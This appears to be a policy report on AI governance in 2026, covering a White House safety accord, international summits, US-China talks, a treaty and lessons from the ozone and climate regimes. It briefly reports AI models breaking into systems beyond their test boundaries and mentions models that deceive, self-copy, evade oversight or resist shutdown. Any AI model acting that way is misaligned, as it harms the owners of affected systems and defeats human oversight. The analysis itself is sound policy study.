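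In their July letter, the insiders asked for tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought no company could credibly slow down alone. The companies wanted the government to verify any slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote posts accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, a senator on the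 left, proposed a ban on superintelligence.

Amodei, Altman and Musk then asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His main objection was that a slowdown would help China. He also spoke of "negative forces" predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

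The objection about China is strongest against a slowdown by the United States alone. In the race between developers A and B, pausing alone halved A's reward and left the danger in place. The objection is weaker if China slows down too, and the July letter asked for tools that would work internationally. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were due to meet the following week, but experts quoted in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) did not expect a deal.

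These arguments also fit Downs's cycle imperfectly. Within days of the alarm, people learned what a solution might cost, and there was little sign of the early confidence he described. Most Americans already doubted that the government would make sure AI was used appropriately.

### What the companies promised

The accord that Trump and the companies signed on 29 September does not limit the pace of development. "Super Intelligence" in its title is the administration's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies building the most advanced models:

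- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the whole arrangement

The accord set no dates. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the White House's AI task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

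| Due by | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large or independent the team must be |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards must be |
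| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Companies only "aim" to do this |

All of these commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties and mentions future "laws or regulations" only as a possibility. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

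A company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment but no fine. One that falsely claims to have met a deadline might be in more trouble, because American law forbids deceiving customers and investors. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers made no such promises.

Some other rules do have legal force. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its 2025 law on catastrophic risks, and the EU can fine developers that break its AI Act. The sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The federal framework behind Trump's June order is voluntary and confidential. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to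 Trump on 9 September, advocacy groups asked for the framework to be published.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, most players who did not know the threshold paid less than they had pledged. The promises should be easier to keep, since they are public, have dates and require little of the companies compared with slowing down. Whether the audits reduce any danger will depend on what the auditors may examine and what happens if they find something wrong.

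### Did the events cause the accord?

The accord followed the incidents and Coxon's resignation, but that order does not prove that they caused it. The government and the industry were already acting, since Trump's executive order and Anthropic's call for a way to pause both came weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. A voluntary accord could also help the companies avoid stricter laws, which gave them a reason to sign regardless of the incidents.

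The accord's wording is better evidence of the incidents' influence than its timing. The companies agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, as some had that summer. The incidents probably shaped that part of the accord, even if the companies would have reached some agreement without them.

The effect of the resignation is harder to judge. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's warning was not new. Coxon's post passed 100 million views, while Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

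Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had prepared the audience. Polls found that Americans turned against them in February and March 2026, and in the first quarter of the year local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. If so, one issue raised attention to another, an effect that Downs's critics say he neglected.

Chance may have mattered too. In what economists call an information cascade, people sensibly copy those who spoke before them. Suppose a danger is as likely to be real as not, and each person who studies it has a 60% chance of judging it correctly. If the first two people announce that it is real, a third who privately disagrees does best to go along, because two judgements outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so thousands of people may agree on the strength of two judgements. If the danger is not real,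 there is a 16% chance that the first two both got it wrong. A cascade can also spread a true warning, so the reach of Coxon's posts is little evidence of whether they were right.

### Has the attention lasted?

View counts measure a burst of interest, so polls are more useful for judging whether it lasts. In October, a month after the resignation, polls showed that most adults still wanted the government to keep AI under human control, although AI remained a low priority for voters.

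The October polls used different questions from September's, so they can't show whether concern was rising or falling, and they don't cover November or December. Monthly counts of news stories or internet searches would be a better guide, as would a poll with the same question each month.

Officials did keep working. The White House task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), and Britain's prime minister proposed an international compact on human control of AI on 30 November. But Peters and Hogwood's finding suggests that official activity can stay high just after public concern has peaked, so the December deadlines are weak evidence that the public was still paying attention. The deadlines may matter more if people had stopped paying attention, because an auditor with a contract will keep checking a company's models after news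 coverage declines.

### Why the same event persuades some people and not others

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's statement about extinction as a blunder or as "fear marketing" by a company about to go public, while others treated it like a warning from an aircraft maker's head of safety. The July letter met similar suspicion. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote that the companies "could just stop", and other critics thought that the leading companies wanted rules to keep out competitors, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

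Someone who fears loss of control will look at the break-ins and see models that ignored boundaries to reach a goal, while a sceptic will see badly secured tests, which engineers can fix. Both can be reasoning correctly from what they already believed.

Suppose two officials each think there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will escape human control. One believes break-ins like these are four times as likely if that danger is real. The other believes careless testing makes them equally likely whether or not it is. After the news, the first official's estimate should rise to about 31%, while the second's should stay at 10%. An investigation that established why the models did it could change the second official's mind, but another break-in of the same kind probably wouldn't.

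Repeated small incidents can even reassure people. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA came to accept damage to the seals in the space shuttle's rocket boosters because earlier flights with damaged seals had landed safely. Seven astronauts died when the seals failed in 1986. In 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judged a manager similarly whether the mission had escaped failure by luck or succeeded without a close call.

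Alarm about AI had not clearly faded by September, when it rose after several disclosures. But the largest response was to a person's resignation, and the break-ins had done little visible harm to the public. If companies keep reporting such incidents without serious consequences, people may come to see them as a normal part of testing.

### Would preparation lead to better rules?

Even an event that persuades nearly everyone to act can lead to bad laws. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with only one senator voting against it. The government later relied on one section of the act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the section did not allow this.

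Rules that follow an alarm may also focus on the last failure. A company could meet part of the White House accord by isolating its test computers better, which would stop similar break-ins but not show how its models would behave elsewhere. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, but this broader scope will make a difference only if the outside auditors look beyond the summer's mistakes.

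Wilkinson and colleagues accept that a crisis can produce badly designed rules, but argue that the result depends heavily on what people have prepared, because officials in a hurry use the plans and institutions they already have. Kingdon's account of policy windows implies much the same. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used for cooling. When governments were ready to agree in 2016, they could move quickly because the United States had already led work on the draft for years.

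For AI, they recommend drafting agreements in separate parts that governments can combine to suit the crisis, with "red lines" that trigger a response. They would give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and have developers build in ways to shut systems down. They also want direct lines of communication between rival governments, joint investigations into what went wrong, and response drills for officials. Governments could leave the hardest arguments, such as who pays and how to enforce the rules, until a crisis makes them urgent.

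The events of 2026 are broadly consistent with the view of Wilkinson and colleagues. The harm was small and fell on a few organisations rather than on all the major powers, and it led to promises by American companies rather than an international agreement. The accord also relied on existing resources, such as company safety teams and outside evaluators. This is only weak support, because Wilkinson and colleagues were writing about much larger crises, and few people would have expected a treaty after a handful of break-ins.

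Governments often neglect to prepare even for dangers they rank highly, as Britain did before COVID-19. Plans also help only if people can recover from the crisis, and a disaster large enough to unite the United States and China might do permanent damage. A smaller one may leave their rivalry unchanged.

Tools for pacing AI were still missing in September. The July letter had asked the government to help develop them, including ways for companies and countries to check on one another. Without them, Trump could not easily have verified the slowdown that others called for, even if he had wanted one. A government that opposes a slowdown today could still fund these tools in case the next incident is worse, since building them would not commit it to using them.

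## Why have international talks on AI produced few binding limits?

Governments had been discussing AI risk together for nearly three years before the break-ins of 2026. They had held four large summits, founded two United Nations (UN) bodies and written one treaty. The summit declarations are political statements, so a government that ignores one breaks no law. The treaty binds only the governments that ratify it, and it does not cover defence.

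### From safety to development

| Summit | Dangers in the text | Who signed | What they agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control, especially through cyberattacks, biotechnology and false information | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Study the risks together and meet again |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades human oversight | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Propose thresholds for severe risks |
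| Paris, February 2025 | Unequal access, market concentration, disruption to jobs, energy use | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | Start voluntary projects |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Few specific dangers | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Share tools and knowledge voluntarily |

Britain called the first summit on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments gave the developers of these models "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. But the governments only encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and reduce the dangers, and accepted that countries might regulate AI differently.

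The most lasting results of the Bletchley summit were efforts to build knowledge. British ministers told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science, and that Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute.

Governments tried to be more specific six months later at the AI Seoul Summit (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that made safety, innovation and inclusivity joint aims. A larger group of ministers signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement.

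The ministers promised to work on thresholds for severe risks, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives help with building biological and chemical weapons as an example. The ministers were also concerned about models that deceive people or copy themselves without permission. They wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

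Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised in Seoul to publish risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company could choose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to punish a company that changed them.

The governments never produced their thresholds. The Paris statement dealt mainly with access to AI, work, the environment and AI that serves the public interest. J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States did not sign. Britain also refused, but its government complained that the text did too little about national security and lacked practical detail on global governance. Stronger language on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it probably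 would not have satisfied Vance.

India, the first developing country to host one of these summits, focused on spreading the benefits of AI. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, even though Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration did not conflict with that position because everything in it was voluntary.

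The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while the commitments on severe risks almost disappeared. Governments find it easier to sign a text that commits them to little, but the later hosts also invited many more countries, so the longer list doesn't show how many would have rejected a stricter text.

### What each side wants

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration presented AI as a race the United States must win. It told officials to sell American AI systems to allies and to resist Chinese influence in international bodies. But the plan also called for testing advanced models for national security dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The administration objects much more to foreign or international control than to the idea that AI can be dangerous.

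China's government supports international rules in principle. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, called for human control of AI and a greater say for developing countries, and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' technology. China would benefit from that last principle because the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships there with 28 nations, most of them developing countries.

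The EU has gone furthest in adopting binding limits of its own. Its AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while encouraging people to use trustworthy AI, so the same law covers both discrimination by hiring systems and loss of control over AI. A common international standard would suit the EU because its companies would otherwise face stricter rules than their competitors abroad.

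Many lower-income governments want computing power, training and a place in the negotiations before limits on models they do not build, and African AI strategies mostly follow this order. Other countries can easily agree to help, as two UN resolutions from 2024 show. The United States led one in March on safe AI for sustainable development, and China led one in July on helping developing countries build their skills and infrastructure. Each rival supported the other's text, and the General Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither resolution is binding or sets out how much anyone must pay.

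All four groups can support keeping AI under human control and away from biological weapons. But governments can endorse "human control" with quite different safeguards in mind. The phrase can mean that an officer approves a missile strike, that a person reviews a benefits decision, or that engineers can shut down a model that resists.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have also negotiated directly. Their officials first met to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a statement of principle that included no inspections.

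Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start government talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials held the first round in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the two countries' trade consultations. This arrangement gives the AI talks regular meetings and senior officials, but it could also expose them to tariff disputes.

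Xi visited Washington later that month. The two governments announced they had established an AI dialogue, with the next round due in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

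On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

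Those details matter because a government that reports an accident reveals something about its most advanced systems. If it expects the other side to use a warning for propaganda or spying, it will keep quiet. The government also has to learn about the accident first, and in both countries that depends largely on what companies report.

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. They and their officials described the result differently:

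- Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimum guardrails for AI, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control, in the account published by China's government, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That account does not mention military AI.
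- Bessent announced the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives his remarks.

Bessent referred once to "any military decisions" and at other times to "major" military actions. A ship's defences that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would also be very hard to check, since an outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

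On the day of the meeting, Trump also said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific safety mechanism. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The United States was therefore discussing shared dangers with China while trying to slow China's progress in AI.

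Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 (G20) summit of large economies in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, so tariffs were competing with AI for time on the agenda.

### Two UN bodies that advise and discuss

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that include countries the summits had often left out. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civic groups. The assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

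Neither body can set rules. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the assembly confined both bodies to non-military uses of AI. The panel could still help by giving governments evidence that no single country or company controls. The Kenyan and Chinese governments, for example, may give its conclusions more weight than those of a British or American institute.

The United States opposed even the UN's scientific panel on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel can't restrict an American company, so fear of losing the AI race doesn't easily explain the vote. The administration may have worried that scientific advice would lead to rules later, or it may simply have objected to giving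 the UN a role.

### The treaty that is binding

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the exception to these voluntary commitments. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the treaty with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Japan and Israel but not China. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States, then under Biden, signed on the first day.

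Countries that join must make sure AI does not undermine human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, tell people in some settings when they are dealing with a machine, and give people whose rights AI has harmed a way to complain. They must also consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but each country decides this for itself.

The exemptions remove much of what worries AI safety researchers:

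- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though they must still respect international law.
- Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.
- For private companies, a government can either apply the treaty's rules or choose "other appropriate measures".

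A laboratory that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own use might therefore fall outside the convention, even if the model later escaped. The United States and some of its allies had pressed for a treaty that covered only public bodies, and the flexible rule for companies was a compromise.

The convention comes into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025, more than a year after the first signatures, fewer than five had done so. The convention also has no court to enforce it. Governments that join will report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss their failures but can't fine them.

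### The Manchester Compact

Britain is now trying to refocus the talks on safety. In September, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, offered Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" and made it central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) explains that the compact would ask countries to ensure that people can intervene in what AI systems do, to report incidents and to have independent experts check that systems are safe. These measures resemble the accord six American companies signed in September and the US-China warning channel. Burnham could therefore present the compact as an extension of promises Trump and Xi have already made, rather than as the global regulation Trump rejects.

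The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU, India and the African Union, so the compact would cover nearly every major developer. But the group works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. One member can remove a sentence or refuse to sign, so a compact that satisfies everyone may be no stronger than the New Delhi declaration.

Timing is another problem. Burnham warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026), so negotiators will be writing rules for systems that nobody has seen yet.

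Britain also intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting protects British companies from rules that their rivals don't face. But if every government did the same, none would legislate until all the others were ready, which is the collective-action problem that the agreement is supposed to solve.

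### Unclear risk, differing risk or rivalry?

If governments held back mainly because the danger was unclear, they would fund research first and accept stricter commitments as the evidence improved. They did support research. Bletchley led to a scientific report, and the UN created a scientific panel. But at the Paris summit they agreed to less on severe risks than they had in Seoul, even though Bengio and colleagues had published their first full report less than two weeks earlier, in January 2025.

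The agreement on an incident channel looks more like a response to evidence, since it followed the summer's break-ins. But Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold AI talks, so the break-ins probably shaped the talks more than they caused them.

If governments mainly worry about different things, they would sign broad texts that include something for everyone, and the emphasis would change with the host. The summits closely fit this pattern. Britain emphasised catastrophe, South Korea added innovation and inclusivity, France shifted the focus to public-interest AI and work, and India shifted it to development.

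The United States supported work on risk thresholds in May 2024 but refused a milder text nine months later. In that time, the science had not become less worrying, and the rivalry with China was about as intense as before. The main change was a new president with different priorities. This can explain why the summits moved away from safety, but not why the two leading powers have never restricted their own models, since Biden's government did not reach any binding limit with China either.

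Rivalry explains that point better. If rivalry is the obstacle, two competitors who both see the danger should accept measures that leave their relative strength unchanged, and reject those that could lose them a lead or let the other side inspect their systems. The American and Chinese agreements fit that pattern almost exactly. They cover a warning channel, further talks and human involvement in the use of weapons, while the contest over chips continues. Governments also kept defence out of the remit of the UN bodies and the European treaty. In the Chatham House account of deadlock, China's refusal of inspections is one of the main causes.

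Promises that require little are weak evidence that rivalry is the obstacle, though, because governments that were merely unsure of the danger would also start with hotlines and discussions. The agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons is a better test. Hardly anyone disputes that letting a machine start a nuclear war would be disastrous, so unclear or differing risks should not have prevented a strong agreement. Yet the two leaders only stated a limit, in one sentence, and did not let each other check it. This is one case, and a promise not to automate a decision is unusually hard to verify.

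Rivalry can't explain everything either. Japan, Canada and the European countries are not racing one another for military supremacy, but they still wrote a treaty with a loose rule for companies and were slow to ratify it. They may have wanted to protect their own industries, or seen little point in binding themselves while the leading developers were elsewhere. Rivals could also still agree to limits if the danger becomes clearer. In the race between developers A and B, the more both sides feared disaster, the less trust they needed to stop together.

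Rivalry and the lack of any accepted way to verify restraint therefore seem to be the main reasons why the United States and China have no binding limits. Differing priorities better explain the weak summit texts. Uncertainty makes both problems worse, because a government that doubts the danger has little reason to open its laboratories to a rival. More research alone is unlikely to produce a treaty, but it could make governments more willing to fund ways of checking on one another.

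## How did governments come to act on other uncertain dangers?

Governments have sometimes accepted binding limits before they were sure of a danger. In 1987 they agreed to cut production of chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer, although nobody had yet proved that the chemicals were doing so. They have done much less about climate change, where the science is far stronger. Their response to pandemics has also been disappointing, but they dealt successfully with the year-2000 computer fault.

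| | Ozone layer | Climate change | Pandemics | Year-2000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How certain was the science? | A plausible theory, little measured damage | Strong, and stronger every decade | Certain to recur, nobody knows when | Fault and date certain, damage unknown |
| Did the main parties see the same danger? | No | In principle, but they expected different losses | Yes, but they feared different things | Mostly |
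| What did action cost? | Little, once substitutes existed | A new energy system | Money, and some control over vaccines and samples | Hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly spent by the owners of the computers |
| Who could enforce it? | Member countries, by refusing trade | Nobody | Nobody | Regulators and customers |
| What resulted? | Production almost ended | Pledges far short of the goal | A treaty not yet in force | Few serious failures |

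### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the usual gases in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, break down and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation.

The evidence was still thin when governments began to negotiate the Montreal Protocol in late 1986, as the chief American negotiator told the US Senate years later (Benedick, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). Thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss of ozone outside the polar regions. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. The few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed it falling.

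The discovery of the ozone hole, which people often credit for the treaty, probably added to public alarm, but negotiators couldn't use it as proof. British scientists had reported in 1985 that spring ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. The hole did not fit the models, and Benedick recalled that most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes. Proof came in March 1988, six months after the signing, when an international review found that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were responsible for the hole.

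Chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, before ozone was visibly affected. Nobody knew about this threshold until the world had crossed it. In the Magdeburg experiments, cooperation collapsed when the threshold was unknown. The ozone negotiators agreed on a timetable of cuts and a penalty for countries that stayed out, so they didn't have to find the threshold.

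Governments didn't agree about the danger either. The European Community opposed controls, relying largely on data from its own chemical companies, and Benedick's team once found an official European instruction on a French manufacturer's letterhead. An Indian diplomat told him the danger was a "rich man's problem".

The treaty they signed in Montreal was a compromise. HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British government's edition of the text, sets out these limits for CFCs:

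- a freeze at the 1986 level, soon after the treaty took effect
- 80% of that level from July 1993
- 50% from July 1998

Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could wait ten years longer. Experts would review the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority representing half of the members' consumption could then tighten the limits for everyone. Governments tightened them once they had proof, and later extended the treaty from 8 chemicals to more than 90. While the science was still uncertain, they had agreed to a partial remedy and a procedure for strengthening it.

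Substitutes made this easier. According to Dialogue Earth, the American company DuPont, which had a quarter of the CFC market, identified the leading replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that CFC makers were also the companies best placed to sell the replacements. European producers still insisted during the talks that alternatives were too costly or did not exist, so the treaty both benefited from substitutes and helped to create the market for them.

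The United States had little reason to free ride. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the Montreal Protocol was not a prisoner's dilemma, because some important countries would have gained by cutting CFCs alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. It valued the benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined. Acting alone would therefore have returned about $65 for each dollar spent.

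Other countries had less to gain, so the treaty gave them a reason to join by banning trade in CFCs, and later in products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Suppose ten countries all trade refrigerators with one another. Each trading partner is worth 1 unit to a country, and giving up CFCs costs 3 units. Without a ban, a country saves 3 units by staying out, however many others join. With a ban, members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders:

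| Other countries that have joined | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 |

Once more than six others have joined, a country no longer gains by staying out. Inside Climate News describes the same tipping point in the real market, which shrank for outsiders as membership grew. But the ban also discourages the first few countries from joining. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because it took effect only after at least eleven ratifications covering two-thirds of world consumption, and because the United States wanted to join anyway.

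Barrett writes that members never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat of them was enough. A study published by Routledge also concluded that the restrictions did much to attract signatories. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' costs of complying, so we can't tell how many would have joined under the threat alone.

Every country has since ratified the treaty, which has ended 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The ozone hole still varies with the weather. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 hole among the least severe in two decades, while the American agency NOAA (2026) ranked the 2026 hole seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA expects the ozone layer to recover later this century, but Down To Earth's *Repair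 delayed* (2026) warns that leaks of chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to ten years.

### Climate change

In 1992, governments signed a UN convention that set a shared goal of preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate. Almost every country joined, and Barrett notes that compliance was perfect because the convention didn't require anyone to cut emissions.

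The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required cuts averaging about 5%, but only from industrialised countries and only for 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, and by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to take part, which could cancel out the penalty.

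Sunstein attributes the difference between Montreal and Kyoto to what the United States expected to gain from each. Influential studies suggested that it would lose from Kyoto even if every other party complied. Better enforcement can't make a country want an agreement like that. In response to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, the environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable and that the comparison understates how different the two problems are. Sunstein's explanation can hold even if the studies were wrong, as long as American politicians believed something like their conclusions. Magraw's second objection is harder to answer, because replacing one family of chemicals is a much smaller job than replacing coal, oil and gas.

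Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. This brought in nearly every country, including China and India, though the United States left for a second time in January 2026. The pledges fall far short of the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and, if possible, to 1.5°C. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces the latest figures from the UN Environment Programme:

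| | Change in emissions from 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 45% cut |
| Pledged | 11% to 15% cut |

Even the path in the first row would exceed 1.5°C for decades. If governments keep their pledges, the world will warm by about 2.6°C this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Still, the UN report finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts.

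The Montreal Protocol on ozone may have done more for the climate than the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 Montreal had cut greenhouse emissions four times as much as Kyoto was meant to.

### Pandemics

COVID-19 showed every government that pandemics were dangerous. The World Health Organization reports that its members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. But countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing germs and the products made from them, and it will then need sixty ratifications to take effect.

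The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange in which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous germs, and participating drug companies would make about 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, at least half of it free. Poorer countries have reason to be wary because they would hand over samples first and rely on a promise of vaccines later. Indonesia stopped sharing bird-flu samples in 2007 for this reason. Governments should find it easier to agree on fair rules because they can't know where the next pandemic will start, but harder because they already know which countries make the vaccines.

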